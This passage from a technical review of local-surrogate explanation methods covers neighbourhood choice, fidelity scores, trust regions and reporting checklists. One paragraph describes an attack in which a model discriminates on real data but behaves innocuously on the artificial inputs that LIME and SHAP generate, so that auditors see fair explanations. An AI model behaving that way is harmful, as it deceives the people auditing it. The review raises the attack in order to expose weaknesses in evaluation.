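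On a table of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, meaning that the surrogate reproduced 92 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear regression trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67, so the surrogate kept none of the network's advantage over linear regression. If a network has learned the true average cost for every kind of patient, its best linear approximation is the ordinary regression line, so a linear surrogate can't represent what the network adds to linear regression.

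By that reasoning, the surrogate should do about as well as the regression, so the drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh fitted and scored all the linear models on the same points, a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausible for medical costs. Eshbaugh may not have used the same points for all the models, so the surrogate's lower score is weaker evidence than its failure to beat the regression.

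In another experiment, on California house prices, he trained on the middle 80 per cent of the income distribution, then tested on held-out homes from that range and on the top and bottom tenths. λ fell to 0.289 at the bottom but was nearly the same in the middle and at the top, about 0.65. Measured against the true prices, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle but 0.086 lower at the top. A user who saw only λ could not have detected this reversal, because λ doesn't depend on the prices. A local score has the same limitation if x₀ lies in a region where f has had no training data.

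Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, report how well their models agree with human markers separately from how well surrogates agree with the models. They trained six language models to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions. The models' agreement with human markers was between 0.78 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then fitted random forests to predict the models' scores from 61 measurable features of each essay, such as sentence length and vocabulary. These global surrogates had an R² between 0.81 and 0.95 on held-out essays.

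Features that matched the marking rubric had 90 to 95 per cent of the total importance for Expression, but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions. Of the 20 most important features, 75 to 90 per cent were the same for both traits. The models might be scoring Conventions by general signs of good writing, or the features might measure grammar and punctuation too crudely, since they rely on simple rules. The fidelity score is consistent with either explanation. It also can't establish the ranking of the features, because many of the 61 are formulas built from the others, and a surrogate can swap one for another with little loss of fit. The language models received only the text as input, not these features.

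## Ways of choosing the neighbourhood and reporting the score

An evaluator has to specify a neighbourhood before scoring an explanation, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't help in choosing one. Researchers have proposed several rules, each of which works well for some models and badly for others.

### Shrinking towards the explained input

One rule is to make the neighbourhood as small as possible. If f is smooth, the surrogate's coefficients then approach the gradient of f at x₀. *S-LIME* argues for the gradient as the target because its meaning is well defined without a reference input. Each component is the rate at which f changes at x₀ as one feature changes.

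But the slope at x₀ can be a poor guide to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with x₀ = 1. The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the curve is nearly flat at x₀, with a slope of only 0.034. The least-squares line on [0, 1] has a slope of 0.73. They also note that the gradients of deep networks can vary so quickly between nearby inputs that they look like noise. SmoothGrad reduces this problem, but it requires choosing how much noise to add.

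Tree models are the extreme case, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Consider a tree with a single split, which returns 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let x₀ = 1. With points drawn uniformly from [1−r, 1+r], the best line has a slope of 0 for every r up to 0.5. For a larger r the slope is

3(r² − 0.25) / (4r³)

which is 0.56 at r = 1 and 0.24 at r = 3. A rule, one of the remedies in *S-LIME*, suits this tree well, since "the output is 1 when x is at least 0.5" describes it exactly, without any neighbourhood.

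### Sampling where real data lie

Another rule is to use only points that resemble real data, because the output of f elsewhere is an extrapolation, as Sarpong and Commey point out. They also describe an attack on LIME and SHAP by Slack and colleagues, which uses a model that discriminates on real data but behaves innocuously on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then look innocuous too. A surrogate fitted to the artificial inputs could have a high fidelity score, because it matches the model there.

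*DLIME* (2019), a deterministic version of LIME for medical diagnosis, replaces LIME's random perturbations with existing data. It finds the cluster of data relevant to x₀ and fits a linear model to it. Repeated runs therefore give the same explanation.

Real data can be sparse near x₀, and a cluster of patients may extend far from the patient being explained. Laugel and colleagues add that the person explaining the model may not have its training data. Correlated features can also mislead a surrogate fitted to real points, as the example of f = 2x₁ showed.

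A generative model, one trained to produce new realistic examples, can supply more points. But Sarpong and Commey note that this second model must be checked too. If it produces unrealistic patients, the fidelity score has the same weakness as before, only harder to see.

The rule is also too narrow for some purposes. A security tester may care most about inputs that no ordinary user would submit. For a loan applicant, however, a combination of features that no applicant could have is irrelevant, even if it is close to x₀ by the chosen distance.

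### Sampling around the nearest class boundary

A classifier's output may be almost constant around x₀, so a small neighbourhood can contain only one class. Laugel and colleagues therefore move the fitting distribution to the nearest place where the class changes. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate points in balls of growing radius around x₀ until f puts one in a different class. Call the closest such point x_border.
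2. Draw N new points uniformly from a ball around x_border. The ball's radius was 0.3 in their experiments.
3. Query f for the class of each point.
4. Fit the surrogate to the points and their classes.

They argue that a surrogate meant to describe a decision needs examples of both classes. They also argue that features with a strong influence over the whole data set can otherwise hide those that matter locally. Their surrogates reproduced the black box's classes near x₀ better than LIME's did.

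If f(x) = x² and the label is positive when f(x) ≥ 0.25, the decision boundary nearest to x₀ = 1 is at x = 0.5. A ball of radius 0.3 around that boundary covers [0.2, 0.8], which doesn't include x₀. A line fitted to f on this interval has a slope of 1, half the slope of f at x₀. The input x₀ = 5 has the same nearest boundary, so it would get the same explanation, although f(5) = 25 and f(1) = 1.

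The result can also depend on chance. The input x₀ = 0 is equally far from the boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, so a random search might find either, giving a slope of −1 or 1. Laugel and colleagues claim only that their search finds one of the closest boundary points, given suitable settings. Which boundary point is closest also depends on the units of the features, such as whether income is measured in pounds or thousands of pounds.

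These objections matter less to someone who wants to reverse a decision. A rejected applicant needs to know what separates rejection from approval, so the boundary is the right place to look. When two boundaries are about equally near, the applicant should see both. Someone asking how sensitive a risk estimate is to small errors in the data needs a neighbourhood centred on x₀ instead.

### Choosing the width by the score

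Evaluators can also try several widths and keep the one with the best R², as *S-LIME* does in its experiments. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) add stability as a second criterion in *OptiLIME*, which lets the user choose a balance between stability and adherence, another name for local fidelity. They tested it on an artificial data set and a medical one, and report that the medical explanations made sense both clinically and mathematically.

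Changing the width also changes the points used to score the surrogate. The next table compares x² with the one-split tree, both at x₀ = 1. The tree's R² is 0.75(1 − 0.25/r²) for r above 0.5.

| Radius r | Slope for x² | R² for x² | Slope for the tree | R² for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.9993 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
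| 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

The highest R² is always at the smallest radius for x² and at the largest for the tree. The tree's slope at r = 10 is close to zero, because a single step spread over a wide interval looks nearly flat. Adding stability as a criterion wouldn't change the choice for the tree, because with 5,000 samples its slope varies less between runs, relative to its size, at r = 10 than at r = 1.

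Han and colleagues recommend dividing the perturbed points into training, validation and test sets, as is usual in machine learning, and tuning settings on the validation set. As far as they know, implementations of LIME don't do this. The split would prevent overfitting to a small number of samples, but not the problem in the table. In ordinary machine learning, a setting such as the penalty changes the model while the test data stay the same. Here the neighbourhood's width changes the test data too, so a good score on fresh samples doesn't show that the neighbourhood was well chosen.

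A better procedure would be to fix the evaluation distribution first, based on the question the explanation has to answer, and then choose the fitting width that scores best on it. Searching for a width is then harmless, as long as the final score is computed on new points. In *S-LIME*, the width with the highest R² recovered the most relevant parts of the light curves, so the simpler rule of choosing the width by R² sometimes works.

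### Recovering a model that is already simple

Han and colleagues propose the model recovery test as a sanity check that doesn't involve a fidelity score. If f itself belongs to the class of surrogates, the explanation should be f. Formally, a method passes if the fitted surrogate g* equals f for some noise distribution of the type the method uses.

When features are continuous and f is linear, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input fail, because they return contributions instead of weights. Han and colleagues confirmed this with linear and logistic regressions on their two data sets.

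They trace the failure to a mismatch in the loss. The on/off methods compare f at the perturbed input with g at the vector of ones and zeros that marks which features are on. Suppose f(x) = 3x and x₀ = 0.1. With the feature on, f returns 0.3 and g receives a 1, so the coefficient is 0.3. If g received the actual input, 0.1, the coefficient would be 3, and the method would pass.

This correction isn't enough for every class of surrogate. Suppose f(x) = sin(πx), x₀ = 1, and the surrogates are sine functions of unknown frequency. An on/off method queries f only at 0 and 1, where f is 0, so no weighting of the two points can distinguish f from a function that is 0 everywhere.

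The recommendations that follow depend on the type of feature:

| Features | Methods that Han and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, or corrected versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input |
| Binary | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion |
| Discrete with more than two values | None of the eight, so the user has to design a method with discrete noise |

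The test separates methods by the kind of noise they use, but not by its scale. When f is linear, a line fitted with normal noise of any width recovers it exactly, so every width passes. Han and colleagues leave the choice of width to the context. Some users may want contributions rather than slopes, so failing the test is a serious fault only when they read contributions as slopes.

### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

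The rules so far concern the points used to fit or score a surrogate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the points are only one part of a wider choice, and that a general demand for faithful explanations settles none of it. They write a faithfulness score for an explanation e as

Faith(e) = A over ω from ν of [ ℓ(ω) ]

- ν is the distribution of comparisons. Each comparison ω gives an input to set against x₀.
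- ℓ is the assessment rule, which turns the outputs of f at the two inputs into a result that is more or less favourable to e.
- A is the aggregation rule, usually an average, which combines the results into one score.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores, including infidelity, in this form. Two test whether the coefficients predict or track changes in the output. Three test whether disturbing the features named in the explanation changes the output, and the other three test whether those features are enough to support the output.

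Scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as the four-feature example from the discussion of infidelity shows. The output in that example is 20 with every feature on. Sufficiency is the drop from 20 when only the two top-ranked features stay on, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are turned off, so higher is better.

| Coefficients | Top two features | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
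|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one score, and any two scores rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. These reversals come from interactions between the features. Switching off only feature 1 lowers the output by 12, so a large coefficient on it improves the infidelity score. But with only features 1 and 2 on, the output is 1, compared with 6 for features 3 and 4, so features 1 and 2 do very badly on sufficiency. Switching a feature on never lowers the output, so the function isn't erratic.

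Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for this kind of disagreement: researchers might have rival ideas of faithfulness, measure the same quantity with different errors, or fill in a shared but incomplete idea in different ways. They favour the third. A list of coefficients can be read as a prediction of how the output changes, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the most important ones, and a test of one reading may not agree with a test of another.

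The argument about coefficients is convincing, but the formula supports it less than Shanklin and colleagues suggest. They admit only scores whose assessment rule uses nothing except the outputs of f at x₀ and the comparison points. This condition excludes the rival view that faithfulness concerns a network's internal computation. The eight scores share one standard of accuracy partly because of how they were selected.

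Another of their conditions affects the choice of width. The evaluator may not use further outputs of f to select or reweight points in the comparison distribution, apart from reference information fixed independently of the explanation. Searching for the width at which an explanation has its highest R² breaks this condition, but finding the nearest class boundary beforehand and using it for every explanation could arguably satisfy it.

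### A case study: notices of credit denial

In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the regulation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to test how far a practical setting can settle the open choices in measuring local fidelity.

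In 2022, Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares a declined applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) among the factors, and the notice sent to the applicant names the k factors with the largest shares.

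Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, a faithfulness score gives the same ranking as this procedure. The evaluator replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the values in the reference profile, drawing each group with a probability set by the Shapley weights. The score is the correlation between the fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's factors that the evaluator replaced.

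A notice explains why the creditor refused the applicant instead of approving them, which favours a reference profile that only just qualifies. One of the regulation's example methods compares the applicant with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A borderline reference also suits the notice's educational purpose of showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

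The legal reason is weaker than the other two, because the regulation's second example compares the applicant with the average among all applicants. The regulation therefore permits a reference near the threshold but does not require one.

How to treat interactions remains open. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the credit-use entry were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

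Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify how it divides joint effects, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules to later work. The case study narrows one choice and clarifies another, but it doesn't fully specify how to score a notice.

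### Reporting a range of scales or a region

An evaluator who can't justify one neighbourhood can report the score at several radii, as Laugel and colleagues did for individual predictions. The curve of these scores shows where a surrogate stops approximating f well. This takes more queries, since 1,000 new points at each of ten radii require 10,000 outputs of f. If the curves of two surrogates cross, the evaluator must still decide which radii matter.

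Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turn the question around. They fix the lowest acceptable fidelity, θ, and look for the largest region around x₀ in which an explanation meets it. The region is a hypercube, which allows every feature to move by up to w in either direction, and the task is to find

the largest w such that fidelity(x) ≥ θ for every x with all |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ w

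Fidelity here is measured at each point separately, so one point with poor fidelity disqualifies a region, even if the average over the region is high.

In the worked example, the condition is that the error |f(x) − g(x)| is at most δ. The table gives w for three surrogates of x² at x₀ = 1.

| Largest allowed error δ | Tangent: 2x − 1 | Least-squares line: 2x − 2/3 | Constant: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
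| 0.01 | 0.10 | none | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | none | 0.05 |
| 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

The tangent has the larger region under strict tolerances and the least-squares line has the larger region under loose ones, so the evaluator must now choose a threshold instead of a neighbourhood. This may still be an improvement, because people often know what error they can accept. A bank might tolerate an error of 0.02 in a probability without having any view on kernel widths. The constant's region is a useful baseline here too, because even an explanation with no features has a very large region where f is flat.

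With only queries to f, nobody can check every point in a hypercube. The algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues, Ecertify, works by trial and error:

1. Start with a candidate half-width and query f at up to Q points in the region.
2. If every point meets the threshold, accept the region and try a larger one, for instance with twice the half-width. The next round samples only the part outside the accepted region.
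3. If any point fails, try a half-width midway between the largest accepted value and the one that failed.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds and report the largest accepted half-width.

One way to choose the points is to draw them uniformly. Another is to draw random centres and sample around each, using more centres and fewer points per centre as the search proceeds. A third starts with many centres and repeatedly keeps the half with the lowest fidelity nearby, so that more queries go where a failure is likely.

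For uniform sampling, the probability that the lowest fidelity among the sampled points is within ε of the true minimum is at least

1 − exp(−Q · F)

where F is the share of the sampled region with a fidelity within ε of that minimum. With Q = 1,000 and F = 1 per cent, the chance of missing all such points is at most 0.005 per cent. With F = 0.1 per cent, the limit is 37 per cent. A small F is quite plausible with many features. If the poor fit is confined to half the range of each of ten features, it occupies 1/1,024 of the hypercube, and 1,000 uniform samples would miss it about 38 per cent of the time.

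The sampled minimum can't be lower than the true one, so the algorithm can miss a failure and accept a region that is too large, but it never rejects a good one. The bound depends on F, which the evaluator has to estimate, so "certified" means that a failure is unlikely under that estimate. A report should include the number of queries and the estimated bound.

A hypercube can include unrealistic combinations of feature values, because all the features can reach their limits at once. Its size also depends on how the evaluator scales the features. But it is easy to check whether a new input falls inside the region and, if it does, to reuse the existing explanation instead of fitting another. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest both this use and comparing explanation methods by the sizes of their regions.

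### What a report of a score must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They present it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies each item to the fidelity score of a local surrogate.

| Checklist item | What to state for a fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Which model, which inputs, and whether the score uses a probability, a logit or a label |
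| Features | Columns, words or super-pixels, with their scaling and any binning |
| Baseline | What replaces a part that is switched off |
| Perturbation distribution | The fitting and evaluation distributions, and their weights |
| Sampling design | How the code draws points, and whether it scores the surrogate on new ones |
| Mathematical properties | For instance, whether g(x₀) must equal f(x₀) |
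| Approximation and randomness | Numbers of samples, seeds, and variation between runs |
| Sanity checks | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | The exact formula of at least one score of each kind |
| Known failure modes | For instance, correlated features or a flat f |

One of their worked examples addresses every item, yet its score can't be reproduced. It explains a credit-risk model with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, and reports "infidelity = 0.012 at Gaussian noise σ = 0.1". It omits the number of perturbations, whether σ is in the original units of the 14 columns or in standard deviations, and whether the evaluator rescaled the explanation. SHAP values are contributions, but infidelity under added noise requires slopes, so the reader also needs to know how the evaluator converted them.

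The checklist needs three additions for fidelity scores. A report should give the score of a constant surrogate on the same points. It should state how the evaluator chose the width, and whether that search used the same points as the final score. When it averages over many inputs, it should give the spread and the number of undefined or excluded cases. Shanklin and colleagues would also include the reasons for the choices, so that a reader can judge whether the score fits the use, in addition to recomputing it.

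Sarpong and Commey also suggest an order of checks for when two methods disagree about a prediction. The evaluator first confirms that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and then measures each method's sampling error against a run with more samples. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of this matches.

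For the worked example, a report that another person could reproduce takes only a few lines:

- Black box and input: f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1, comparing raw outputs.
- Surrogate: 2x − 2/3, from ordinary least squares without a penalty, on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from [0, 2] with equal weights and a stated random seed.
- Choice of interval: fixed before fitting, because users expect x to change by up to 1.
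- Score on 5,000 new points from the same interval: an R² of 0.94 and a root-mean-square error of 0.30, against 1.19 for the best constant.
- Error at x₀: the surrogate is 0.33 too high.
- Score on [0.9, 1.1]: a root-mean-square error of 0.33, against 0.12 for the best constant.
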